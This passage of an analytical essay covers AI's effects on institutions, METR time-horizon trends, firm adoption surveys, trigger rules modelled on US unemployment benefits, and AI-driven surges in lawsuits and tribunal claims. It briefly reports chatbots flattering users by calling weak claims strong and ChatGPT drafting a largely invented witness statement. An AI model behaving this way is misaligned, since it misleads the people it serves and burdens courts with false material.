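| Verified signal | Claims that somebody has checked or tested, as opposed to claims that read well | A reading from a tested sound meter, among fifty fluent complaints |
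| Legitimacy | People's acceptance that an institution has the authority to decide | Residents who lose still obey the ruling |
| Authentic provenance | A record of which model, data, instructions and people produced a document | The council can see which parts of the noise report an engineer wrote |
| Integration capacity | How much AI judgement an institution can absorb before people stop treating its decisions as authoritative | Residents accept software that sorts complaints but not software that grants the permit |

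Lovén compares legitimacy to a shared stock that an institution depletes whenever it issues a machine-drafted decision no person has checked, and rebuilds when its decisions turn out to be right. An institution that depletes too much of it may not notice, because it goes on issuing rulings while the people it serves stop caring about them.

The remedy is to rebuild institutions around checking. The C2PA technical standard already records where photographs and other media came from, but nothing comparable exists for legal opinions or audit reports. Lovén wants such systems to be public infrastructure because a commercial product would use up trust without restoring it. Licences could also cover particular AI-assisted procedures, much as pilots need separate ratings for some types of aircraft.

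*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) accepts that AI should make checking easier too, since checking is also thinking, but finds limits that reasoning cannot remove. A model cannot use a measurement that nobody has taken, and it cannot give itself public authority. Software can check the arithmetic in a noise report, but somebody still has to put a microphone in the street. Provenance might also become easier to establish if companies agreed to keep the records, though legitimacy and integration capacity look harder to secure.

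Lovén's *AI-Augmented Science and the New Institutional Scarcities* (2026) argues that integration capacity is the tightest limit, because AI displaces a journal or a university only if people start to accept its output as real judgement. The essay doesn't measure how much AI judgement people will tolerate. That amount may grow as they get used to it, which would weaken the case for moving slowly.

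### Why Hartzog and Silbey would keep institutions human

In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), Boston University law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey think that better checking would not be enough. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They define an institution as the norms and values that people share across a field, such as higher education. A university is one organisation that puts those norms and values into practice. People maintain these norms by acting on them. For example, when a newspaper prints a correction, it fixes an error and also shows reporters and readers that accuracy matters.

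Hartzog and Silbey first argue that AI erodes expertise. When a retiring official hands over to a successor, the successor learns how things work and adapts it to new circumstances. If software takes over instead, nobody learns, and the remaining officials lose skills they no longer practise. They think this happens whether the software is right or wrong. People become less skilled and less valued when it is right, and somebody has to find and repair the error when it is wrong.

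Hartzog and Silbey also argue that AI cuts short the process of deciding. An insurer's program that selects which medical bills to pay contains moral choices, but the patient sees only that her costs have risen. A person applying the same rule might notice that it was unfair, say so and get it changed. When a warning system reported American missiles, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged it a false alarm and disobeyed orders by not passing it on. Hartzog and Silbey doubt that AI could replace such a person, since a machine has nothing to lose and its objection would carry no weight.

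Finally, they think AI isolates people. Colleagues and neighbours learn to trust one another partly by working through awkward disagreements, while a chatbot agrees with its user and makes those disagreements easier to avoid. They cite a survey of people who had received shoddy AI-generated work from a colleague, in which 54% thought the colleague less creative and 42% less trustworthy. The survey shows that bad AI output damages relationships at work, but it doesn't show that careful use would do the same.

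Hartzog and Silbey admit that slow, expensive institutions also lose public trust, but they think institutions are for much more than efficiency. They imagine a taxpayer who receives a demand for $100,000 because the tax authority's new AI system found unpaid tax. Officials cannot explain the figure, but they assure her that the system is unbiased and makes no calculation errors. Even if the sum is correct, she cannot argue with the reasons for it or tell whether someone in the same position would owe the same amount. A faster system would send more of these demands, and they would be just as arbitrary.

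Their remedies are less developed than their diagnosis. They reject voluntary ethics principles and risk-management rules as half measures. They would ban some uses of AI outright, such as facial recognition surveillance, but such a ban would not stop a judge from letting a chatbot write her opinions.

In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, Marcus praises the article but thinks its criticism applies to current generative AI, not to every kind of AI that people might build. Some of the criticism does depend on the limits of today's systems, including the claim that AI can only recombine past data. Better models could also explain a tax demand. But a machine would still have nothing to lose, however capable it became.

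### Compared with what?

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replies that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with ideal institutions. Real courts and universities often fall short of that ideal, he writes in an abstract that *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* on Indisputably reprints. A person who cannot afford a lawyer must choose between imperfect help from AI and no help at all. A tenant who never sues over her deposit takes no part in the legal system, so AI cannot deprive her of that experience.

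Paul Horwitz, who reviews both articles in Jotwell, thinks the two sides differ in how much risk they will accept. Perlman would weigh costs and benefits for each use of AI. Hartzog and Silbey consider the danger so severe and so hard to reverse that precaution should come first. Horwitz also asks whether AI started the decline of institutions. Trust in them had been falling for years, and he points to a 2020 staff revolt at the *New York Times* as a sign that people had already stopped respecting institutional roles. If he is right, keeping AI out would not restore the trust and respect already lost, and Hartzog and Silbey do not claim that it would.

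### Results, or people who answer for them

Suppose that software could decide appeals over welfare benefits exactly as the best tribunal would, give accurate reasons and cost almost nothing. If a tribunal's value lies in its decisions, a government should switch at once, because far more people could then afford to appeal. Hartzog and Silbey's reasoning leads to an objection that, unlike one about errors, better software can't resolve. No official would have listened to the claimant or have to defend the decision, and nobody would have learned to judge by sitting on the panel.

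The two positions overlap, since Krier cares about consent as well as results, and Hartzog and Silbey spend many pages on mistakes. But they would still judge the building site differently. Krier would be pleased that ten households reached an agreement without giving up an evening. Hartzog and Silbey would probably regret that the neighbours never met and that the developer never had to face the baby's parents. Krier could reply that few residents go to planning hearings anyway.

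Alyssa Battistoni makes another objection, which Condon describes in *The Chicago School's Coasean Incoherence*. By treating pollution as something to trade, Coase dropped the judgement that it is wrong, and with it the question of whether one person is dominating another. A family that accepts $8,000 because the rent is due has agreed to the noise, but may still feel that the developer bought something the family should never have had to sell. Krier concedes that poor people may sell their rights cheaply because they need the cash.

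The right balance probably differs from task to task. Someone correcting her address with an agency doesn't care whether a person or a machine enters it, but a defendant facing three years in prison has good reason to want a judge who must explain the sentence and whom a higher court can overrule. A government could therefore automate work like address changes and keep people for decisions like sentencing. But officials often learn to handle hard cases by working on routine ones, which automation would take away. Officials who stay in charge also need time to review decisions, because one who signs 200 machine decisions a day can hardly answer for any of them.

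### What would favour each side

Part of the dispute is about facts that institutions could measure.

| What to observe | Favours rebuilding around AI | Favours keeping people in charge |
|---|---|---|
| A choice between an AI decision and a slower human one | Few people choose the human | Many do, even when they know the error rates are equal |
| Staff who work without AI for a week after years of using it | They do as well as before | They miss errors they used to catch |
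| People who lose a case | They accept the result as often as they would from a person | They appeal or disobey more often |
| Streets that use bargaining agents | Rich and poor households get similar terms for similar harm | Households with better agents get better terms |
| Cases the rules did not foresee | The institution finds the problem and changes the rule sooner | The same mistake continues until outsiders expose it |

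Lovén proposes the first of these measures, along with the rate at which people dispute decisions, and admits that both would reveal problems late. They can also mislead, since a tenant facing eviction may choose the human judge simply because the case will take longer. Someone who believes that a prisoner is owed a human judge, however accurate the software is, would not change their mind because of any measurement, so legislatures would have to settle that question as a matter of principle.

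Krier expects people to try agents first on small matters, such as office thermostats and parking disputes, which would also suit a trial. A city could let agents negotiate late building work in randomly chosen districts and keep ordinary hearings in the others. After three years it could compare how many deals people made, who was paid and how many residents complained. That would probably be too short to show whether neighbours had lost the habit of settling things together. If the trial went badly, the city could bring the hearings back, provided it had kept enough staff who knew how to run them.

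## How much warning there will be, and rules that take effect on a signal

People who want to prepare for human-level AI now and people who want to wait for evidence disagree first about how much warning there will be. Those who expect little warning can cite good measurements of how fast the best models are improving, and those who expect plenty can cite good measurements of how slowly employers have put AI to use.

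### How fast models improve

The best-known measure of AI improvement is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Their organisation, METR, pays experienced programmers and other specialists to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which that chance is one-half. It indicates how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model runs. When a model succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster than a person.

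OpenAI's o3 model had a time horizon of about 110 minutes in spring 2025, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In March, METR corrected an error that had raised some recent values. Anthropic later estimated a doubling time of roughly four months.

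METR then ran short of hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models succeed at almost all of it. In May METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and the same day added a notice to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months after o3, models would not have reached 16 hours until early 2027.

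The tasks behind the 16-hour horizon come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each is self-contained. The horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can do two days of anybody's job, and the fair comparison is with a new employee who knows nothing about the firm. Models do worse on messier work. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR found that horizons for other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer, grew at similar rates but differed greatly in length. It expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

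A 50% success rate also doesn't show how consistent a model is on each task. When METR first measured GPT-5, its horizon at that success rate was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between an hour and a half and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This combines the two patterns Narayanan describes, consistent results on some tasks and unpredictable failure on others.

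### How slowly firms adopt AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that about 18% had in the winter of 2025–26. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026) gives 22% for the end of July. The share rose by about a fifth over those eight months, while a horizon that doubles every four months would have quadrupled.

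Most of this use is shallow. Of the firms that use AI, 57% do so in three or fewer parts of the business, most often sales and marketing, and only about 2% of employers have cut jobs because of it. AI use is much more common among small firms in a Goldman Sachs training programme, at 86%, but The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that only 15% have fully built it into their main operations. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese press report, describes a survey of executives at about 6,000 companies in four countries. Some 69% of the companies used AI, but over 90% of them had seen no effect on employment in three years.

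Estimates of AI use depend heavily on whom researchers ask. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares surveys from late 2025. In one, 18% of firms used AI; in another, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs; and in a third, which questioned executives, 78% of the labour force worked at a firm that had adopted AI. Allen thinks most of the gap probably comes from what each survey samples and counts, since most firms are tiny and most people work for large ones. But weighting the 18% Census figure by employment raises it only to 32%, so the wording of the questions and the choice of respondents probably matter a lot too.

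A government that tracks AI adoption by counting firms could badly misjudge how many people work for firms that use AI. Businesses with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers. In spring 2026, 37% of these businesses used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). If the rest started tomorrow, the national share of firms using AI would rise by little more than half a percentage point, but perhaps a third of all employees would work for the firms that had just started.

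### What each trend implies for warning time

Both trends can be real because a laboratory needs only one model that succeeds at a task, while thousands of firms have to find a use for that model and reorganise their work. How much warning each trend gives depends on the danger.

Job losses come through employers, so employers' use of AI is the better guide to them, and it suggests that governments have years to prepare. If the share of American firms using AI grew by half a percentage point a month, it would reach half in early 2031. New technologies rarely spread at a steady rate, though. A firm that has already connected AI to its records can switch to a better model in a day, so job cuts could spread faster than the initial adoption of AI did.

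Model capability is the better guide for cyberattacks and machine-written lawsuits, which don't depend on employers adopting AI, and it gives much less warning. Suppose some attack requires a model that can do a month of expert work, or about 160 hours. Going from 16 hours to 160 takes a little over three doublings, which is 23 months if the length of task models can do doubles every seven months, and 13 months if it doubles every four.

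Some of that time passes before the public knows anything. METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, often publishes much later, and skips some models. The company that built the model may have been using it internally before releasing it. Thirteen months would also be a short time for a legislature to act. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the Centre for Future Generations, points out that the EU's AI Act took over three years to pass. In three years, the horizon would grow 35-fold even if it doubled only every seven months.

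### How earlier forecasts fared

Good forecasts would give more warning, but long-range forecasts of AI have a poor record. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when AI would reach major goals. The experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, or from older predictions that had already failed. A forecaster who does well on questions about next year may still do badly on questions about 2040, and nobody can check those answers until then.

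Firms have predicted their own use of AI surprisingly well. At the start of 2025, about 9% expected to be using it within six months, and Allen finds that about 9% were using it by the end of June. Last winter, 22% expected to be using it within six months, which matches the share using it in July. Firms now expect that share to rise by another three percentage points by early 2027.

The models themselves have often improved faster than expected. In 2020, researchers released MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43%, and the researchers expected the test to stay difficult for years, but GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023. Progress so far has also been faster than the seven-month doubling time implied.

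Some of the bolder predictions can soon be checked. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that powerful AI systems would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei said this January that models would perform like Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years, or by early 2028. A more cautious forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, predicts that horizon growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies recently gained a lot by using more of their computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and that this use can't keep growing so fast once it is a sizeable part of the total. METR can't test the prediction properly until it has longer tasks.

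### How a trigger works

A government that doesn't trust forecasts can write a rule that takes effect when a measurable condition fixed in advance, called a trigger, is met. The rule has to specify an indicator, a threshold, an action and a way to end the action, and the data must arrive soon enough to be useful.

The United States has had such a rule since 1970. Most states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. When unemployment in a state is high, the Extended Benefits programme provides up to 13 or 20 more weeks. The state and the federal government split the cost equally, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance*.

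The main indicator is the insured unemployment rate, which is the number of people claiming regular benefits divided by the number of workers the insurance covers. The programme averages it over 13 weeks. According to *Federal–State Extended Benefits Program*, a federal rule, the extra payments start when

I ≥ 5% and I ≥ 1.2 × (I₁ + I₂) / 2,

where I is the latest 13-week average and I₁ and I₂ are the averages for the same weeks one and two years earlier. So the rate has to be high, and also at least a fifth higher than usual for the season. Some states add a second test based on total unemployment, which includes people who aren't claiming benefits. Bell, Hedin and colleagues (2021), in *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely*, give 6.5% as the level below which that test stops payments in California.

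Averaging keeps one odd week from setting off the payments, but it also delays them. If the insured unemployment rate jumped from 2% to 6% and stayed there, the 13-week average would not reach 5% until the tenth week. If the rate jumped to 15%, the average would reach 5% in the third week. New York's average reached 5.27% in the week ending 19 April 2020, and the extra payments began on 4 May, according to a U.S. Department of Labor notice. Arizona's began only on 14 June. Even Arizona's start was quick compared with ordinary legislation, because officials already had the law, the claims offices and the workers' records.

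The payments last at least 13 weeks and then continue until the indicator falls too low. The programme's most serious failure has been stopping them too early. By April 2021 it had switched off in 33 states and territories, which California Policy Lab's *Extended Unemployment Benefits Are Being "Turned Off"* (2021) attributes to the indicator rather than to any recovery. The insured rate counts only people on regular benefits. Someone who uses up her 26 weeks and moves to Extended Benefits is no longer counted, so the rate falls as more people come to depend on Extended Benefits. More than 300,000 people had been receiving these benefits before they stopped, according to *Why Extended UI Benefits Turned Off Early in 33 States* (2021).

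Arizona's figures show the problem. In late October, the Labor Department's *Trigger Notice No. 2020-41* (2020) put the state's insured unemployment rate at 6.59% and its total unemployment rate at 7.8%. Six weeks later, *Trigger Notice No. 2020-47* (2020) put them at 4.78% and 6.9%. The insured rate had fallen by more than a quarter and the total rate by only about an eighth, and the payments ended on 12 December. Arkansas had been without them since 17 October, although 7% of its workers were still unemployed.

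Congress did no better when it chose an end date itself. It created a separate emergency programme in July 2008 and let it expire in December 2013. The Economic Policy Institute calculated that 27 states would have kept longer benefits in 2014 if payments had continued until unemployment fell to 6%, and 37 if the level had been 5%.

### Designing a trigger for AI

A trigger for AI job losses could go wrong in similar ways. Suppose the insured rate climbs from 4.5% to 5% and then 5.4% in successive years. The last figure passes the 5% test but fails the comparison with earlier years, which requires 5.7%, or 1.2 times the average of 4.5% and 5%. That comparison suits a sudden recession but would miss the slow decline in vacancies that Leicht describes. The insured rate would also miss most graduates who never find a first job, since they usually can't claim unemployment insurance.

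The share of firms using AI would be a worse indicator. The Economic Innovation Group puts it at 10% in September 2025 and 17.3% in November. Much of that jump came from the Census Bureau changing its question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function. A law with a 15% threshold would have taken effect because the Bureau reworded its survey. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that a Census economist opposed the change because it meant starting the series again. METR has also had to change its tasks. A law that relies on measures like these should name who may revise them and require the old and new versions to run side by side for a while.

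A single survey result can mislead even when the question stays the same. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* cites a household survey in which daily use of generative AI at work rose by only half a percentage point in the year to August 2025. The same survey showed a rise of nearly three points in the year to November.

A trigger also saves only the time politicians would have spent deciding. If it goes off when job losses begin, the payment system from the earlier example will start four years late, or one year late if the government has already done the cheap first part of the work. To remove the remaining year, the government would need an indicator that changes a year before jobs disappear, and nobody has shown that one exists.

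Employers' plans could signal a rise in AI use, which firms have predicted well, but they are unproven as a signal of job cuts. Executives and employees also disagree about whether AI will reduce employment. In the survey that @IT describes, executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while American employees expected it to increase employment by 0.5%.

### When people ignore the signal or change the rule

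Even a well-designed trigger depends on people acting when it goes off. Sarma and colleagues note that AI has already passed professional examinations, made tests meant to last for years obsolete, and gained users very quickly. None of these led to a dramatic change in policy, though any of them would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier. The RAND researchers think this is partly because thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and because people dispute what a milestone means once AI reaches it.

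They would therefore use thresholds to make officials reconsider their plans, without committing them to a fixed response. Two of their examples are AI that completes several-week software projects on its own and AI that automates more than half of AI research. If either happened, a ministry whose plans assume that human-level AI is decades away would have to review those plans. This is a sensible use of uncertain evidence, but the ministry could still do nothing after the review. Unemployment payments are different because officials know in advance what the money is for.

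Anthropic once promised to pause development if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, but it would have borne the losses from a pause and had the power to cancel the pledge. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and removed the pledge, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Laws are harder to change, but legislators can still move a deadline as it approaches. An amendment to the EU's AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start. It postponed those duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into some regulated products, the National Law Review reported. The Centre for Future Generations had expected the Act to be difficult to amend.

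Neither change shows that the original commitment was wise. Legislators who learn that a rule is badly designed should be able to delay it, and Collingridge would have wanted them to. But a family relying on a payment, or a company that has spent money to comply early, needs to know how easily legislators can undo the rule. A government could require a public vote and written reasons before anyone suspends a trigger, which would make it harder to suspend one quietly but wouldn't prevent a bad decision.

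### What could settle the dispute by the end of 2028

The headline share of firms using AI probably won't do much to resolve the disagreement. At the present pace it would reach about 34% in July 2028, which both sides could easily explain. The indicators below should distinguish better between the two views. The thresholds for job cuts are only rough suggestions.

| Indicator | Latest reading | Would favour faster preparation | Would favour waiting |
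|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon on new, longer tasks | 16 hours or more, in May 2026 | About 1,000 hours by mid-2028, or six months of full-time work | 170 hours or less, or about a month |
| Success on repeated attempts at the same task | Narayanan's team found reliability improving far more slowly than accuracy | Reliability catches up | Agents still fail unpredictably |
| AI-using firms that use it in more than three parts of the business | 43% | A large majority, including the biggest employers | Little change, even as more firms try AI |
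| Employers that have cut jobs because of AI | About 2% | 10% or more | Still below about 4% |
| Share of AI research that AI carries out | Only the companies have good data | Outside evaluators confirm that it is above half and that progress has sped up | It rises, but progress doesn't speed up |

The figures in the first row assume that horizons double every four or seven months. If horizons get long but employers change little, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view on jobs, while strengthening the case for early security measures. Job cuts might also come late, since one prediction is that wages will change first.

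Governments should be wary of relying on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. Sarma and colleagues describe a METR trial with AI tools from early 2025 in which experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Surveys of AI researchers could be wrong by as much in either direction, so evaluators need access to AI companies' own records.

Testers also need time to prepare. Timing an expert on a 1,000-hour task means paying that person for about six months of work, and a reliable test needs many such tasks. Governments that want trustworthy results in mid-2028 would have to start paying for that work in 2027.

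## Courts, agencies and journals when writing costs almost nothing

Since about 2023, anyone with an internet connection has been able to get a passable legal claim, grant application or short story from a chatbot. The effort of writing them used to limit how many people submitted, and chatbots have removed much of that limit. US federal courts now receive far more cases from people without lawyers and haven't visibly slowed down, but an Australian workplace tribunal with a similar surge has begun to miss its targets.

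### Who started suing

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases from fiscal years 2005 to 2026, excluding prisoners' petitions and organised mass litigation. For most of that time, about 11% of cases involved a self-represented litigant, someone who sues or defends a case without a lawyer. The share was still 11.4% in 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. In a second federal dataset, the share is about three percentage points higher but shows a similar rise.

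Self-represented cases averaged about 23,000 a year until 2022 and reached 41,490 in 2025. Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs without lawyers, whose cases roughly doubled, while cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell slightly. The difference matters because plaintiffs, unlike defendants, choose to go to court.

Self-representation grew mostly in cases where the main early task is writing a clear account of what happened, such as civil rights and consumer credit claims. It hardly rose in fields such as patents, which need long expert work. The growth was also widespread. In all but six states, the 2025 count was higher than in any year before 2023.

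Vermont had the sharpest rise, from about 45 self-represented cases a year to more than 1,100 in 2024. Nearly all the new plaintiffs wanted a judge to make the immigration agency decide applications it had left waiting, so the agency's backlog added to the court's caseload. One widely shared online guide advised drafting the claim with Microsoft's Copilot and paying a freelance lawyer $150 to check it. Vermont is too small to explain the national trend, since leaving it out lowers the national share by less than half a percentage point.

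Each case also generates more docket entries, the court's record of every motion, response, order and hearing. Shah and Levy matched the cases to 46 million of these entries. By spring 2025, a self-represented case generated 23.3 entries in its first 180 days, compared with 16.9 before AI. Because there were also more of these cases, their total entries per court rose by 158%. Cases with lawyers on both sides generated 23% more entries each, perhaps because lawyers use AI too.

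Yet the share of cases finished within 180 days hardly changed. Before AI, judges dismissed about 60% of the self-represented cases that ended within 180 days. Afterwards they dismissed 63%, and self-represented litigants still won outright less than 1% of the time.

### Looking for AI in the documents

To find out whether people were using AI to write these claims, Shah and Levy took 1,600 complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) from a public archive, choosing 200 at random from each year from 2019 through 2026. They removed the court's automatic header and ran the text through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. They counted a complaint as a hit if Pangram gave any probability above zero that AI had written some of it.

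Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, when almost nobody could have used AI writing tools, so false alarms seem rare. It flagged 1% of complaints from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026. These figures show that AI text is spreading through federal complaints, but they can't be used to estimate how many self-represented plaintiffs use AI. The sample includes complaints by lawyers, and it underrepresents people without lawyers because lawyers, journalists and researchers upload most of the archive.

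Everyone gained access to chatbots at about the same time, so researchers have no group without AI to compare against. Shah and Levy don't claim to have measured how many of the new cases AI caused.

### Better-looking claims, no better results

Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se*, a separate analysis of about 2.8 million federal filings, finds a similar rise in the share of self-represented plaintiffs, from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release to 16.9% after it. In the last quarter of fiscal 2025, they brought 22.3% of cases.

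Cohen-Sasson then looked for AI text in 12,842 complaints that people filed without a lawyer under civil rights and other federal statutes. The method scores three features of AI prose: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Some people write that way without AI, so the increase over earlier years is the useful figure. Among complaints written without a court's standard form, the share flagged as AI text rose by 13.9 percentage points.

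The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of six legal citations per thousand words compared with 4.4 in other recent complaints. But among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61% of the flagged ones and 54% of the others. Flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant answered. The percentages imply that flagged plaintiffs won three of 47 clear judgments and the others won 28 of 333. These numbers are too small to show a real difference. Many recent cases are still open, so these figures could change.

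Cohen-Sasson suggests several explanations for the higher dismissal rate among flagged complaints. Federal judges first ask whether the facts in a complaint make the claim plausible, and extra citations don't supply missing facts. Easier drafting may also bring in weaker cases, and chatbots tend to agree with users, so they may tell a plaintiff that a poor claim is strong. The higher dismissal rate is consistent with Shah and Levy's fairly stable totals because flagged complaints were less than a fifth of the finished cases in that comparison, so they would raise its overall dismissal rate by only about one percentage point.

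More people may still be getting something by going to court. Shah and Levy count over 900 early settlements a quarter in self-represented cases by mid-2025, up from about 390. But the poorest plaintiffs don't seem to account for most of the growth, since the share of self-represented plaintiffs who qualified for a fee waiver fell from 42% to 36%.

### Debt, politics and the word "burden"

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy attribute too much of the recent rise in self-representation to AI. Household debt has grown, and people who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford lawyers. In 2025 the Trump administration also cut back federal enforcement of consumer and civil rights law, leaving more people to sue for themselves. According to the response, the paper's own data show that the self-represented share rose from 10%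 to 14% between 2008 and 2012, after the financial crisis, though Shah and Levy describe the share as stable in those years. If the response is right, hardship alone can produce much of a rise like the recent one.

Debt is a weak explanation for this rise, because people sued over debts are defendants and the growth came from plaintiffs. The retreat from federal enforcement could explain part of the jump in 2025, but the share had already risen by three percentage points in the year to September 2024. AI remains the most likely main cause, though nobody has measured its contribution.

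Georgetown Law also distrusts AI detectors, which can wrongly flag the work of people writing in a second language, and points out that the test of Pangram that Shah and Levy cite didn't use legal documents. Pangram flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which answers much of this criticism, at least for false alarms. Georgetown Law's response also wrongly says that all 1,600 complaints came from people representing themselves.

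The response is partly right to object to calling these cases a "burden." Among cases that ended within 180 days, outright losses fell from 19% to 13%, so the new plaintiffs don't look worse than earlier ones. But a good claim often takes more of a judge's time than a bad one, so a court can run short of judges even if every new plaintiff deserves to win. The response is more persuasive about remedies. Filings by people with lawyers have grown too, and companies that sue debtors in bulk in state courts also use AI. A rule aimed only at people without lawyers would not limit those companies' filings.

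### A tribunal that is falling behind

Australia's Fair Work Commission handles disputes between workers and employers, including claims of unfair dismissal. Tomlinson and Meers, in *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?*, quote its president, Justice Adam Hatcher, who says the commission used to receive a little over 30,000 cases a year. It received about 40,000 in the year to June 2024 and 44,000 the year after. The commission's *General Manager statement* (2026) reports another 44,039 in the next ten months, a pace of nearly 53,000 a year.

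The Fair Work Commission has to cut about 11% from its budget even though its workload is 75% higher than three years ago, according to QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals ‘perfect storm’ as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026). If its budget had otherwise stayed the same over those three years, the cut would leave it with about half as much money for each unit of work. iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings* reports that the Commission has begun to miss targets, such as the share of decisions it makes within 12 weeks.

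To test the filter, Hatcher told ChatGPT that his employer had dismissed him and gave it a few facts that made a weak case. In less than ten minutes he had an application ready to file and a witness statement containing a largely invented story, according to Mondaq's *Rise Of AI “Slop” Fair Work Claims*. The chatbot also suggested that he might receive A$15,000 to A$40,000. But he considers it a gain for justice that dismissed workers can now learn within minutes that the Commission exists and that they have 21 days to apply.

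Hatcher thinks AI is the only reasonable explanation for most of the growth. HFW's *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent?* considers another explanation, that recent laws gave the Commission new kinds of dispute to handle, but reports Hatcher's reply that the growth came from the traditional kinds. Other things have added to the work, including about 1,400 rulings on whether an employer had dismissed the worker at all. A 2020 court decision made most of these rulings necessary.

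The survey evidence is less decisive. *Drowning in dismissal claims* (Shannon and Rothfield, 2026) reports that 40% of applicants in dismissal and related cases admitted using AI, while Commission members estimate the figure is nearer 50%. If 45% of all 53,000 applicants used AI, that would be about 24,000 people, which roughly matches the growth since 2023. But AI could explain nearly all of that growth only if hardly any of those people would have applied without it.

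The British evidence is mostly testimony. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, said in a lecture this year that almost every individual without a lawyer now uses AI, and that courts should prepare for many more claims. Tomlinson and Meers reply that nobody yet knows where, or by how much, AI is increasing claims. They want research on how it might do so, since a chatbot might tell people that a remedy exists, persuade them that their problem is a legal one, or fill in the form. The right response depends on which of these is happening, because a simpler form would help people who already know their rights, but a page limit wouldn't deter someone who has just learned that she can claim.

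### Why a few more cases can mean a long wait

A modest rise in filings can overwhelm a court because the wait depends on how much spare time the judge has. Suppose one judge can close 100 cases a year, taking them one at a time in order of arrival. Cases arrive at random, and some take much longer than others. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from filing to decision is

T = 365 / (C − F) days,

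where C is the number of cases the judge can close in a year and F is the number people file.

| Cases filed a year | Average time from filing to decision |
|---|---|
| 60 | 9 days |
| 80 | 18 days |
| 90 | 37 days |
| 95 | 73 days |
| 99 | 1 year |
| More than 100 | No stable average; the backlog keeps growing |

When filings rise by half, from 60 to 90, the wait becomes four times as long, because the judge has hardly any quiet weeks left in which to catch up after a busy one.

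Longer cases increase waits just as extra cases do. If each case took 10% more work, the judge could close only about 91 a year. Even if filings stayed at 90 a year, the average wait would eventually grow from 37 days to about 13 months. The rise in docket entries may therefore matter as much as the rise in filings.

The model may also explain why two courts respond so differently to similar growth. Total federal civil filings in 2025 were about 14% above their average before AI. An increase of that size would lengthen the wait from 9 days to 12 for the judge with 60 cases, and from 24 days to almost four months for one who started with 85.

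The model doesn't account for judges taking easy cases first, working longer hours or reading less carefully. Federal courts now handle far more paper in the same number of days, so either their staff had time to spare before, or they are now working harder or giving each document less attention. We can't tell which from how long cases take. A litigant is worse off if her judge skims her evidence, even if the ruling arrives on time.

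### Magazines, funders and public comments

The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* temporarily stopped accepting submissions in February 2023, when it received about five times its usual number. Its editor, Neil Clarke, said the extra submissions drowned out the writers he wanted to hear. He could in principle have hired more editors. Federal courts, by contrast, can't refuse cases wholesale, and only Congress can create more judgeships.

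Research funders can limit how many applications each person submits. In September 2025 the US National Institutes of Health began accepting no more than six grant applications a year from each lead researcher, after some researchers submitted large numbers of applications that AI may have helped to write. Limits like this work when an institution knows who is applying. A magazine that accepts stories from strangers would find a limit harder to enforce, because a writer can invent a new name.

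For funders and journals, extra submissions mostly waste effort. If a funder can pay for only 100 projects and applications rise from 500 to 1,000, reviewers read twice as much to choose the same number of projects, and each applicant's chance falls from 20% to 10%. Researchers may then apply more often to make up for the lower odds, which adds to the reading. Courts differ because every extra claimant is entitled to a decision.

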